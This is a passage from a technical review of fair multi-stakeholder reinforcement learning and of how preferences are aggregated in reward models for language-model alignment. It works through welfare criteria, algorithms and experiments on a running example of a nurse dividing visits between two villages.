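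Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the table isn't guaranteed to be optimal for nonlinear welfare, but they claim to prove that it always converges. Their proof relies on the claim that one round of updating shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was. This is false when two actions are nearly tied. Take the Nash product and a state with two actions, and suppose that one table lists (4.01, 1) and (1, 4) while another lists (4, 1) and (1, 4.01). No entry differs by more than 0.01. But the update selects (4.01, 1) from the first table and (1, 4.01) from the second, so the updated entries that depend on this state can differ by about 3γ. The algorithm may well converge in problems without near-ties, but the proof doesn't establish that it always does.

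The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a taxi serves several routes on a grid and can carry one passenger at a time, and each route counts as a stakeholder. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both, ahead of three alternatives:

- the best weighted sum that a grid search could find;
- the same learned table with the totals left out when choosing actions;
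- a rotation among policies that each serve one stakeholder.

In the taxi problem, no set of weights produced deliveries on every route. The rotation came close there, but only after a search found the best switching interval, 227 steps, and it did worse at gathering resources.

When the researchers raised the value of a sword from 10 to 50, the weighted-sum agent went from neglecting swords to ignoring gems. The Nash agent kept roughly the same mix, as expected, since the Nash product responds to proportional gains. Learning slowed as the number of stakeholders grew.

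### An approximation with a guarantee

Three of the same researchers later found an algorithm that provably comes close to the best expected welfare, at a cost that is manageable for a few stakeholders. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, work backwards from the end. Let V(s, x, k) be the best expected final welfare from state s with totals x and k steps left. With no steps left it is W(x). Otherwise

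V(s, x, k) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, x + γᵀ⁻ᵏr, k − 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and T is the number of steps in the whole problem. This is exact, but discounting can produce an enormous number of different totals. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration or RAVI, therefore rounds each total down to a multiple of some small number α.

Rounding is safe if small changes in the totals cause only small changes in welfare. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that welfare changes by less than ε whenever the totals change by less than δ altogether. With α = δ/(nT), RAVI finds a policy whose expected welfare is within ε of the best, in time proportional to

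(number of states)² · (number of actions) · (nT²/δ)ⁿ.

The condition excludes objectives that jump, such as a count of the stakeholders who reach a threshold. For the minimum, δ can equal ε. If the nurse's planner must come within a tenth of a day of the best result over ten days, the last factor is 4 million for two villages and 10⁴⁰ for ten villages. The algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of stakeholders, so it does not contradict the hardness proof.

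The guarantee requires a known model of the environment. Peng and colleagues extend it to unknown environments with a second algorithm that explores until it has good estimates for a set of "known" states, then runs RAVI on those states.

They tested RAVI on a taxi problem with 100 steps and two to five routes, using α = 1, which is far coarser than the guarantee requires. The table gives average welfare over ten runs for a selection of settings:

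| Routes and criterion | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Better of two rotating policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 routes, geometric mean | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 routes, geometric mean | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 routes, minimum | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 routes, minimum | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

RAVI did better than the other methods in most settings, and its lead grew with the number of routes. But with two routes, simple rotation did better on the minimum. An exact method can't do worse than any other policy, so the coarse rounding or something else in the implementation must have reduced the welfare RAVI achieved. Computing time was less of an obstacle than the formula suggests, because the calculations for different totals can run in parallel. A single graphics processor ran them about 560 times faster than an ordinary processor.

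### Fairness along the way

Final welfare ignores the order in which stakeholders receive their rewards. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of shipping 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan people in country B spend two months unprotected.

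They distinguish four standards according to when the planner checks the stakeholders' totals:

- Long-term fairness checks only at the end.
- Periodic fairness checks every p steps.
- Anytime fairness checks at every step.
- Bounded fairness checks whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The planner then combines the scores from all the checks, for example by adding them. If each check scores the minimum of the villages' running totals, the nurse's schedules compare as follows:

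| Ten-day schedule | Long-term | Periodic, every two days | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Five days in village 1, then five in village 2 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Split every day | 4 | 12 | 22 |

The first two schedules score the same on long-term fairness. When fairness is checked more often, the schedule of two five-day blocks scores lower than splitting, because village 2 gets nothing for the first half of the posting.

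Each standard needs a little memory beyond the totals. Periodic fairness needs a counter that runs from 0 to p − 1, and bounded fairness needs whatever its condition refers to, such as the number of doses since the last check. A planner who judges a schedule by its worst check must also remember the lowest score so far. At each check, the agent receives the welfare of the totals as its reward, rather than the change in welfare.

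Alamdari and colleagues also prove when a finite memory is enough to track a measure of how each stakeholder is doing. The measure must take only finitely many values, and for each value a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) must be able to recognise the histories that lead to it. A record of which village the nurse visited last meets these conditions. Running totals also meet them over any fixed number of days with finitely many possible rewards, but not if the process can go on forever.

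Adding memory gives the agent more situations to learn about. The FairQCM algorithm reduces the extra learning this requires by reusing experience. If the nurse visits village 1 when the totals are (3, 2), the agent can calculate the reward for the same visit if the totals had been (0, 4), because it knows how the memory changes and how the reward depends on the memory. It trains on these imagined experiences along with the real one. This works because the record of past visits doesn't affect what happens next in the world.

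The first test was a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, each at the counter 80% of the time, and one fresh doughnut per step. A doughnut went to waste if the server offered it to an absent customer. FairQCM accumulated more Nash welfare over 100 steps than agents that stored the same totals but did not learn from imagined experiences, and more than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation with two groups of borrowers, where it stored only the amount by which each group's total exceeded the smaller total.

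### Letting the past fade

Totals keep growing as long as the process runs, which is a problem for a learning agent. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) propose making old rewards fade by multiplying each stakeholder's stored total by a factor γₚ below 1 at each step before adding the new reward. If rewards never exceed 1, the stored total never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ). With γₚ = 0.9, the limit is 10 and a reward loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps. With γₚ = 0.99, the limit is 100 and the half-life is about 69 steps. The number of possible memories still grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, but it no longer grows with time.

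In their experiment, an agent handed out two resources per step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently benefited more from them. Its reward was 90% the change in the welfare of the stored totals and 10% the immediate benefit. When it stored full totals, the agent learned to be fair over runs of up to about 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an agent without memory, while agents with fading memories still did well. A decay factor of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product, but the minimum needed 0.99 because its rewards are rarer, so the agent had to remember further back to learn from them.

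The result shows that large raw totals are hard for a neural network to learn from, but it leaves open whether a planner has to forget. The agents trained for a million steps, which is only 100 complete runs at the longest horizon, and the totals pass through any given level once per run. The differences between totals stay small under a fair policy, and they are all the agent needs when welfare is defined as the minimum. None of the three kinds of memory in the experiment stored only differences, although that kind worked well for Alamdari and colleagues in the lending simulation.

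Forgetting also changes the objective, because the rewards telescope to the welfare of the stored totals, which fade over time, rather than the welfare of the full totals. Suppose the nurse spends 100 days in village 1 and then starts to aim for equal stored totals with γₚ = 0.9. After seven days in village 2, the stored totals are 4.8 for village 1 and 5.2 for village 2, so village 2 counts as slightly ahead even though it has had 93 fewer days.

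Kumar and Yeoh defend forgetting with evidence from psychology that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. This evidence is about how people judge, not how a planner ought to treat them. Forgiveness is also up to the person who was wronged, but here the planner that neglected village 2 forgives itself. Comparing forgetting to ordinary discounting doesn't justify it either, because discounting future rewards makes a visit on day 1 count for more in the return than a visit on day 100, while past-discounting makes the day 1 visit count for almost nothing by day 100.

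A better argument for fading memory involves a participant who arrives late. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With full totals, the planner gives Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice because the planner wasn't neglecting Bob before he arrived. But the planner can avoid this by counting only from the step when Bob joined. A fading memory still doesn't distinguish steps when Bob was absent from steps when he was present and got nothing.

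Whether forgetting is acceptable should depend on how long the disadvantage lasts. A household that missed a food delivery last year may be no worse off today, so a memory that fades as fast as the harm does would be reasonable. But a child who missed a year of school may be worse off for decades. Kumar and Yeoh say correcting past disparities is crucial in long-term healthcare and education funding. They suggest choosing γₚ by how long past allocations should matter, which is the right test, but in their experiments they select it by how well the agent learns. If the two criteria give different values, the planner should look for a better learning method before accepting a memory that fades too soon.

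### Correcting a policy after training

All of these methods train a policy for a particular welfare function. Siddique and colleagues instead start from a finished policy π that maximises the plain sum of rewards, and adjust its choices while it runs. They train a second network, called QFair, on recorded runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. It takes the state and the running totals, and estimates the welfare payments that will follow each action. The adjusted policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

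π(a | s) · exp(λ · Q(s, x, a)),

where Q is the estimate and λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 0 the original policy is unchanged. For a different welfare function, the planner only needs to train a new QFair network on the same recordings.

Siddique and colleagues derive this formula as the best single improvement that keeps the new policy close to the old one. It has three weaknesses:

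- QFair estimates what would happen if the original policy, with some random actions, made all the later choices, so it may undervalue actions that pay off only if the agent stays fair.
- The formula can't introduce an action that the original policy never takes. If that policy always visits village 1, so does the corrected one.
- In practice, the method rescales the estimates at each step so that they always have the same spread across actions. The correction is then just as strong when the choice hardly affects fairness as when it matters a great deal.

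They also prove that the original policy's generalised Gini welfare is at least its total return times the smallest Gini weight. This offers little reassurance, because with weights 0.7 and 0.3, a nurse who never leaves village 1 scores exactly that minimum, 3.

The tests used generalised Gini welfare and three standard learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the corrected policies had the most even populations and the highest minimum population, ahead even of policies trained on Gini welfare from the start. The other two tests were a maze with three kinds of resource and a field with four crops, where each resource or crop counts as a stakeholder. The results for PPO were:

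| Test and policy | Total return | Return of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, original | 290 | 0.03 |
| Maze, corrected | 296 | 0.22 |
| Maze, trained on Gini welfare | 280 | 57 |
| Crops, original | 700 | 0.01 |
| Crops, corrected | 804 | 0.03 |
| Crops, trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 |

The corrected policies were less unequal than the originals by the researchers' measure and had higher totals, which means the originals had not fully maximised the sum they were trained on. But the worst-off stakeholder still got almost nothing. Gini welfare also rises when the second-worst-off stakeholder does better, so a policy can improve its score without helping the worst-off.

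Training on Gini welfare from the start didn't reliably help the worst-off either. It worked with PPO, but with A2C and DQN the worst-off crop still had a return below 0.1.

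## Comparing stakeholders' rewards and choosing a welfare criterion

The methods so far assume that the stakeholders' rewards are given in units a planner can add or compare. For the nurse, this assumption seems harmless because both villages' rewards are measured in days of care. A planner who has to infer rewards from people's choices has no such shared unit.

### What choices reveal about rewards

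Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when the expected returns under one are a positive affine rescaling of the expected returns under the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this for policies that choose one response to each prompt, and the same argument works for MDPs. Suppose J and J′ produce the same ranking, so that J = f(J′) for some increasing function f. Take two policies worth s and t under J′, and toss a coin at the outset to follow the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. Expected returns simply average, so

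f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t),

which means that f is a straight line.

A planner could therefore know how village 2 ranks every policy and still not know whether the village values a visit at 1 or 2. Observed behaviour usually reveals even less than a full ranking. For example, village 2 would ask for a visit every day whether it valued a split day at 0.4 or 0.9.

If the planner doubles village 2's rewards, the village's preferences stay the same, but a visit to village 1 now adds 1 to the sum, a visit to village 2 adds 2, and a split day adds 1.2, so the nurse goes to village 2 every day. The planner could instead add 1 a day to village 1's reward, whatever the nurse does. The table gives the best expected number of days in villages 1 and 2 when the planner applies each criterion to expected returns.

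| Change to the rewards | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any division of whole days | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Double village 2's rewards | 0 and 10 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 5 and 5 |
| Add 1 a day to village 1's rewards | any division of whole days | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |

The doubling doesn't change which policy maximizes the Nash product, because it doubles every policy's score. With the added constant, though, the score for spending m₁ days in village 1 becomes (10 + m₁)(10 − m₁) = 100 − m₁², which is highest when the nurse never goes there. Even a constant of 0.2 a day reduces village 1's visits from five to four.

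### Attempts to fix the scale

The simplest remedy is range normalisation, which gives everyone's returns the same range. It replaces J with (J − worst) / (best − worst), where "worst" and "best" are the stakeholder's lowest and highest expected returns under any policy. Economists call summing the normalised returns relative utilitarianism. Normalisation undoes both changes in the table, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst policies matters equally to everyone. If village 2 already has a doctor and village 1 has none, a visit probably does more good in village 1, but the normalised returns don't reflect this difference.

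The normalised scale also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the nurse could close village 2's dispensary for a day, with rewards of 0 to village 1 and −1 to village 2. This doubles village 2's range, so a visit raises its normalised reward by only half as much as before. Maximising the normalised sum then means visiting village 1 every day, even though the nurse never closes the dispensary.

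For the Nash product, the usual remedy is to subtract a disagreement point or some other benchmark from each return. If village 1 gets its extra 1 a day whatever the nurse does, its benchmark is 10, and subtracting it restores five visits each. Whether that is fair depends on what the extra 1 represents. If it is an accident of measurement, the planner should remove it. But it could represent a resident medic who gives village 1 a full day of care every day. Sending the nurse to village 2 every day would then give both villages ten days of care, whereas subtracting the benchmark would treat the medic's care as something village 1 is entitled to and ignore it when allocating visits. The villages' choices would look the same in both cases, so the planner couldn't use them to tell which case applies.

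Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside the stakeholders' own scales. Their starting point is the textbook case in which an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's utility, however much they already have. They generalise the dollar to any family of transformations φₜ, each of which adds t units of some abstract good to an outcome x. Adding t units and then t′ must be the same as adding t + t′ at once. The good is a common unit if

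uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every stakeholder i, every outcome x and every feasible t. Caradonna and Raines prove that if utilities share a unit, a planner who satisfies versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice, and who compares only gains and losses, must rank outcomes by the plain sum. The restriction to gains and losses excludes the minimum from the start, because finding out who is worst off means comparing levels.

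A common unit has to be something that everyone wants more of, and there may be many such units or none. In the nurse example, one candidate for a single day is to replace a split day with a visit to village 1 with probability q and a visit to village 2 otherwise. Village 1 gains q − 0.4 and village 2 gains 0.6 − q, so both gain when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. With q = 0.5, both gain 0.1, so using this exchange as the unit gives the villages equal weight. With q = 0.45, the gains are 0.05 and 0.15. Counting these as equal amounts of welfare weights village 1 three times as heavily, and maximizing the weighted sum then sends the nurse there every day. With q = 0.55, the weights are reversed and she always goes to village 2. If splitting wasted no time, anything that helped one village would hurt the other, and no common unit would exist.

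For lotteries over money, Caradonna and Raines show that several familiar criteria differ only in their unit:

- Shifting probability in a fixed direction that everyone likes gives a weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and the choice of direction determines them.
- Shifting probability from the worst prize to the best gives relative utilitarianism.
- Multiplying every lottery's distance from the worst prize by the same factor gives the Nash product.

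If people's preferences are diverse enough, these criteria and blends of them are the only ones with a common unit. This rules out many criteria, but Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that the planner needs further economic or ethical grounds for picking a unit.

In their tax example, three households, one of them twice as rich as each of the others, face a tax on one of two goods. Adding up their losses in money favours taxing the second good, but adding them up in a common unit favours taxing the first. The unit is a percentage increase in everything a household consumes, so 1% of a rich household's consumption counts the same as 1% of a poor household's. Counting them equally is an ethical judgement about how much a rich household's money should count, though many people would accept it.

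### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, do without a common scale. Each stakeholder only ranks the policies, as in an election, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Since there are infinitely many randomised policies, a planner can't count how many of them a stakeholder likes less than a given one. Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead. Stakeholder i's rank for policy π is

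Fᵢ(π) = the share of the set of occupancy measures in which i's expected return is no higher than under π.

This is also the chance that a policy drawn uniformly from the set would be no better for i. Rescaling a stakeholder's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change the rank.

In the nurse's triangle of occupancy measures, the ranks are:

| Policy | Rank for village 1 | Rank for village 2 | Sum of ranks |
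|---|---|---|---|
| Always village 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Equal visits | 58% | 58% | 1.17 |
| Split every day | 40% | 40% | 0.80 |

In an ordinary election, the **Borda count** gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The equivalent here is the sum of the ranks, which is highest for equal visits.

Under the **proportional veto core**, any group containing x% of the stakeholders can veto x% of the policies. A policy is outside the core if some group unanimously prefers a set of alternatives too large for the rest to veto. To find a policy in the core, each of the n stakeholders in turn vetoes the policies they like least, up to 1/n of the total volume of policies. Village 1 vetoes every policy that gives it fewer than about 4.5 days. Village 2 then vetoes nearly everything else and leaves the policy it likes best, with 4.5 days for village 1 and 5.5 for village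 2. If village 2 goes first, the numbers reverse. The method therefore favours whoever vetoes last, although both results and every division between them are in the core.

**Quantile fairness** selects the policy with the highest minimum rank across stakeholders. In the nurse's case, that policy is equal visits, with a minimum rank of 58%. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every stakeholder a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many stakeholders there are. Their proof uses the policy at the set's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through this point in a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so this policy has a rank of at least 1/e for everyone.

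They add that no better guarantee is possible, which is true, but their example doesn't show it. It has one state and ℓ actions, and each of ℓ stakeholders wants a different action. An even mixture of the actions then has a rank of at least 50% for everyone, rising towards 63% as ℓ grows. The example works if each stakeholder instead objects to a different action, because the best rank achievable for all stakeholders at once is then ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows.

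Rules based on volumes also rely on the assumption that all occupancy measures count equally. Suppose the planner's software lists two roads to village 1 as separate actions, although they take the same time. A randomly drawn policy now tends to visit village 1 more often, so village 1 needs more visits to reach any given rank. The quantile-fair policy changes from equal visits to about 6.4 days for village 1 and 3.6 for village 2, even though the villages' preferences and the nurse's real options are the same. A planner who uses these rules must therefore justify the list of actions, much as a planner who adds up rewards must justify the units.

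Ranks are nonlinear functions of expected returns, so by Skalse and Abate's theorem a fixed reward can't generally express these rules. The planner therefore has to solve for the policy directly. Finding a quantile-fair policy is fairly easy. The planner estimates the volumes by sampling, then searches for the highest rank at which a linear programme has a solution.

Plurality, which maximises the number of stakeholders who get their own favourite policy, is much harder. Alamdari and colleagues show this with a network in which each point is a stakeholder and each link is a state with two actions, one favouring the stakeholder at each end. Two linked stakeholders can't both get their favourite policy, so the planner has to find the largest group of stakeholders with no links between them, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more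 than 1/√n of the best possible count. Maximising the number of stakeholders whose rank is at least α is also NP-hard for α above 7/8, but it is easy for α up to 1/e, because one policy can then give every stakeholder a rank of at least α. It is still unknown how hard it is to maximise the Borda count, but a quantile-fair policy with rank q earns at least a fraction q of the highest Borda score.

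The researchers solved problems with 243 states and ten stakeholders in under ten minutes per rule, after up to two hours of sampling. An inspector could monitor one of five warehouses at each step, and stakeholders cared about incidents at different warehouses. Some stakeholders' penalties were many times larger than others'. The researchers normalised each stakeholder's expected return to run from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all returns are equal. The table gives averages over ten random instances.

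| Rule | Gini index, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini index, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The results confirm that the sum and leximin perform poorly when stakeholders' reward scales differ. But they don't show that a planner needs volumes to avoid this, because the sum and leximin used raw rewards while the evaluation used normalised ones. The comparison omits the obvious alternative of normalising the rewards first and then maximising the sum or the minimum.

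### What a single reward model aggregates

Developers of language models often ask many people which of two responses they prefer, then fit one reward function to all the answers. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person chooses a over b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))).

If the respondents disagree, fitting one R to their answers aggregates their preferences (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, 2026), even if nobody has chosen a welfare function.

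*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each option wins half of its pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward is the same for all three, and an arbitrary tie-break could select A or C. If the planner keeps the two groups' answers separate and maximises the minimum or the Nash product of their rewards, it selects B, and both groups get 0.5.

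The pooled model is right by a utilitarian standard, which also ranks the options equally because the two groups' rewards add up to 1 for each. A fair coin toss between A and C gives each group an expected reward of 0.5, as B does. B is therefore better only for a planner who can't randomise, or who cares about realised outcomes and dislikes inequality.

Pooling can also mislead a utilitarian. Suppose 60% of respondents prefer schedule A by 4 units of reward and 40% prefer schedule B by 10. Nearly everyone picks their favourite, so A wins 59% of the comparisons and the fitted reward is 0.36 higher for A. But the average reward is 1.6 higher for B. A would also win 59% of the comparisons if every respondent preferred it by 0.36, and then it would have the higher average reward. More pooled comparisons can't distinguish these cases, since they show only how often each option wins.

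The way the pooled model combines people's rewards thus depends on how strongly they feel. When differences in reward are small, the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight and the fitted reward is close to the average. When the differences are large, the curve flattens and the result is closer to a majority vote.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how large the loss can be when all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each person answers one question. For any method of turning the answers into a policy, there is a population in which the best average reward is at least about η/2 times the method's average reward, where η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in reward. This result also depends on a comparison between people, because the limits of 0 and 1 cap everyone's stake at the same size.

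*The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover the population's average utility up to a positive scale factor, which is enough to choose a policy. However, the method still needs to put individuals' utilities on a common scale before averaging them.

A fitted reward can even override unanimous preferences. Many models compute the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, so they can't fit every comparison separately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* describes earlier results in which the best-fitting linear reward scores b above a although every respondent prefers a. A sum of the respondents' own rewards with positive weights would always score a above b, so the fitted reward isn't such a sum. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies two remedies, a more flexible reward model and better comparison data. It proves that linear rewards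 respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared responses always differ by the same amount. Real data seldom meet these conditions, so developers may have to reweight their comparisons or collect new ones.

Zhong and colleagues instead record which party gave each answer and fit a separate reward for each party. The parties share a small set of underlying features, so data from one party help estimate the rewards of the others. The planner explicitly chooses a welfare function and maximises the lowest welfare consistent with the statistical uncertainty. The method assumes the planner knows who belongs to which party and that people answer honestly.

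Separate models preserve the disagreement but don't fix a zero point for the rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between rewards, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. Zhong and colleagues add a constant C₀ large enough to keep all returns positive, and note that a different C₀ can change the best policy. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' earlier example, one action gives two stakeholders (1, 4) and the other gives (3, 1). With C₀ added to each reward, the Nash product is highest when the agent takes the first action with probability (7 + C₀)/12. If C₀ is 5 or more, the agent should always take the first action, which the plain sum also recommends. A large constant therefore brings Nash welfare close to utilitarianism.

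The model does fix each party's unit of reward, as the difference in reward at which the party chooses the better option 73% of the time. This unit is questionable because a party that chooses the better option 95% of the time appears to care almost three times as much, although its annotators may only have been more careful. If a party's own members disagree, its answers will be less consistent and its interests will look smaller.

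### Mandal and Gan's four axioms

Even when the units of reward are agreed, the planner has to choose a welfare function. Mandal and Gan propose four axioms and prove that, when every state has at least four actions, only the Nash product of expected returns and increasing functions of it satisfy all four.

**Pareto optimality** requires a policy to score higher than any policy it Pareto-dominates. The minimum reward doesn't meet this requirement, since it rates (4, 6) no higher than (4, 4). Generalised Gini welfare meets it if all the weights are positive. The Nash product meets it only when every stakeholder gets a positive reward, although Mandal and Gan say that it meets it. For example, the product gives (10, 0) and (5, 0) the same score, even though the first dominates the second.

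**Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality** requires the comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each stakeholder's returns under them. Suppose two of the nurse's schedules give the villages (5, 5) and (7, 3) days of care. The minimum and Gini welfare with weights 0.7 and 0.3 both rank the first schedule higher. If village 2's care is measured in hours, at eight hours a day, the returns become (5, 40) and (7, 24), and the minimum ranks the second higher. If only village 1's care is measured in hours, they become (40, 5) and (56, 3), and Gini welfare ranks the second higher. The Nash product ranks the first schedule higher in any units.

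**Anonymity** requires the score to stay the same when stakeholders swap reward functions, and all three criteria satisfy it. The axiom is appealing when the stakeholders are individuals but less so when they are groups, because it gives a village of 100 people the same weight as a village of 10,000.

**Continuity** requires that if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as the first. All three criteria satisfy this axiom, which mainly excludes scores that jump as the mixture's probabilities change.

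The plain sum fails only the axiom about ratios, so the theorem needs that axiom to rule it out. Taking logarithms turns ratios of returns into differences, and a continuous ranking that depends only on those differences must be a weighted sum of logarithms. Pareto optimality makes the weights positive and anonymity makes them equal, which gives the Nash product.

A planner who accepts the axiom can measure each stakeholder's returns in any units, but has to treat zero as meaningful, because adding a constant to a stakeholder's returns changes their ratios. The planner must also accept that halving one stakeholder's return offsets doubling another's. Moving from (10, 1) to (5, 2) takes five days of care from one village and gives one day to the other, but the Nash product stays at 10. Someone who thinks five days of care matter more than one, whoever gets them, has a reason to reject the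 axiom.

Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash-optimal policy gives each of n stakeholders at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximises the minimum. Their method of proof yields more than this. At the Nash optimum J, the gradient condition for the sum of logarithms means that the returns J′ of any other policy satisfy

J′₁/J₁ + … + J′ₙ/Jₙ ≤ n.

If returns can't be negative, no single ratio can exceed n, so everyone gets at least 1/n of the most they could get under any policy. With two villages, each gets at least five days. With 100 stakeholders, each is guaranteed only 1% of their maximum, which would be a weak guarantee for someone who did well under the minimum criterion.

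The Nash product looks much harder to learn in an unknown environment. Mandal and Gan measure regret, the total welfare lost over T attempts compared with always using the best policy. Every algorithm's worst-case regret grows exponentially with n for the Nash product, while Mandal and Gan's upper bounds for the minimum and Gini welfare don't depend on n. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the product, which can be as large as Hⁿ with H steps and rewards of at most 1. When each upper bound is divided by the largest possible score for its criterion, the bound for the Nash product is only n times the one for the minimum.

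### Portfolios of policies

Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that covers every p-mean from the minimum (p = −∞) to the average (p = 1), rather than picking one criterion. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for each p, at least one of its policies achieves a fraction α of the best possible score.

The algorithm starts at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of stakeholders. There, the p-mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the best policy for p₀ is good enough for every lower p. The algorithm then searches for a higher p up to which the same policy is still good enough, adds the best policy for that p, and repeats until p reaches 1. The number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't grow with the number of stakeholders, but it requires every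 reward to be positive.

They tested the method on the taxi problem, on a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit whose health workers phone some of the mothers enrolled in its information programme. The algorithm chose from policies trained in advance. The table gives the lowest fraction of the best score over all the values of p they checked:

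| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 3, from randomly chosen values of p | 0.892 | 0.929 | 0.65 |
| Largest portfolio tested | 1.000 (5 policies) | 1.000 (7 policies) | 0.99 (10 policies) |

Three well-chosen policies came within about 6% of the best score for every p, but finding them required solving the welfare problem 15 to 44 times. A method that always tries a new p where the current portfolio looks weakest solved it only three times and still reached 0.92 to 0.94 of the best score. The figures for the taxi don't rise steadily, probably because the learning algorithm doesn't find exactly optimal policies.

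A portfolio is useful for a committee that can't agree on p but can discuss what each policy would do to each group. It doesn't settle which units to use for each group's rewards. In the nurse's original problem, equal visits are optimal for every p, so one policy is enough. If the planner doubles village 2's rewards, the best number of days in village 1 becomes 6.7 for the minimum, 5 for the Nash product and 0 for the average. The committee would then be debating fairness, although the spread of options came entirely from the choice of units. Two policies with nearly equal scores can also treat particular stakeholders very differently, so a missing policy can matter to someone even when the figure is 0.98.

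### Asking people for the weights

A planner can also ask people how they would trade off the objectives. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does this for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. Respondents compared two sets of system-wide outcomes on six measures, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list, and could answer that the choice was too close to call. In most earlier surveys, respondents instead chose which of two patients, or which of two patient characteristics, should have priority.

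The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures. They prove that without some such restriction, the amount of information needed can grow exponentially with the number of measures. Their algorithm used each answer to rule out weights and choose the next question. The 26 respondents answered about 40 questions each, with a range of 17 to 74. The average weights were:

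| Measure | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance a heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

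Each person then answered ten further questions, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding those marked "too close to call". For the 13 people who had explained their choices in words, the weights predicted 82%, while language models that were also given the explanations predicted at most 79%. A weighted sum is therefore a reasonable summary of these people's preferences. The large standard deviations show that the weights differed widely between people, especially the weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, whose standard deviation exceeded its mean.

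Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it in a simulation based on transplant records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible for a planner with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the finer weights. The weights mattered more for equity. Compared with the simple rule, the trained policy raised the transplant rate from 60.8% to 66.2% for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and from 56.2% to 59.5% for biologically disadvantaged patients.

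Those percentages of the optimum depend on where utility is zero. The raw utilities were 0.308 for the existing policy, 0.441 for the trained one and 0.466 with perfect foresight. Adding 0.5 to all three would change no one's preferences, but it would raise the existing policy's score from 66% to 84%. The order of the policies and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful, but the percentages are not.

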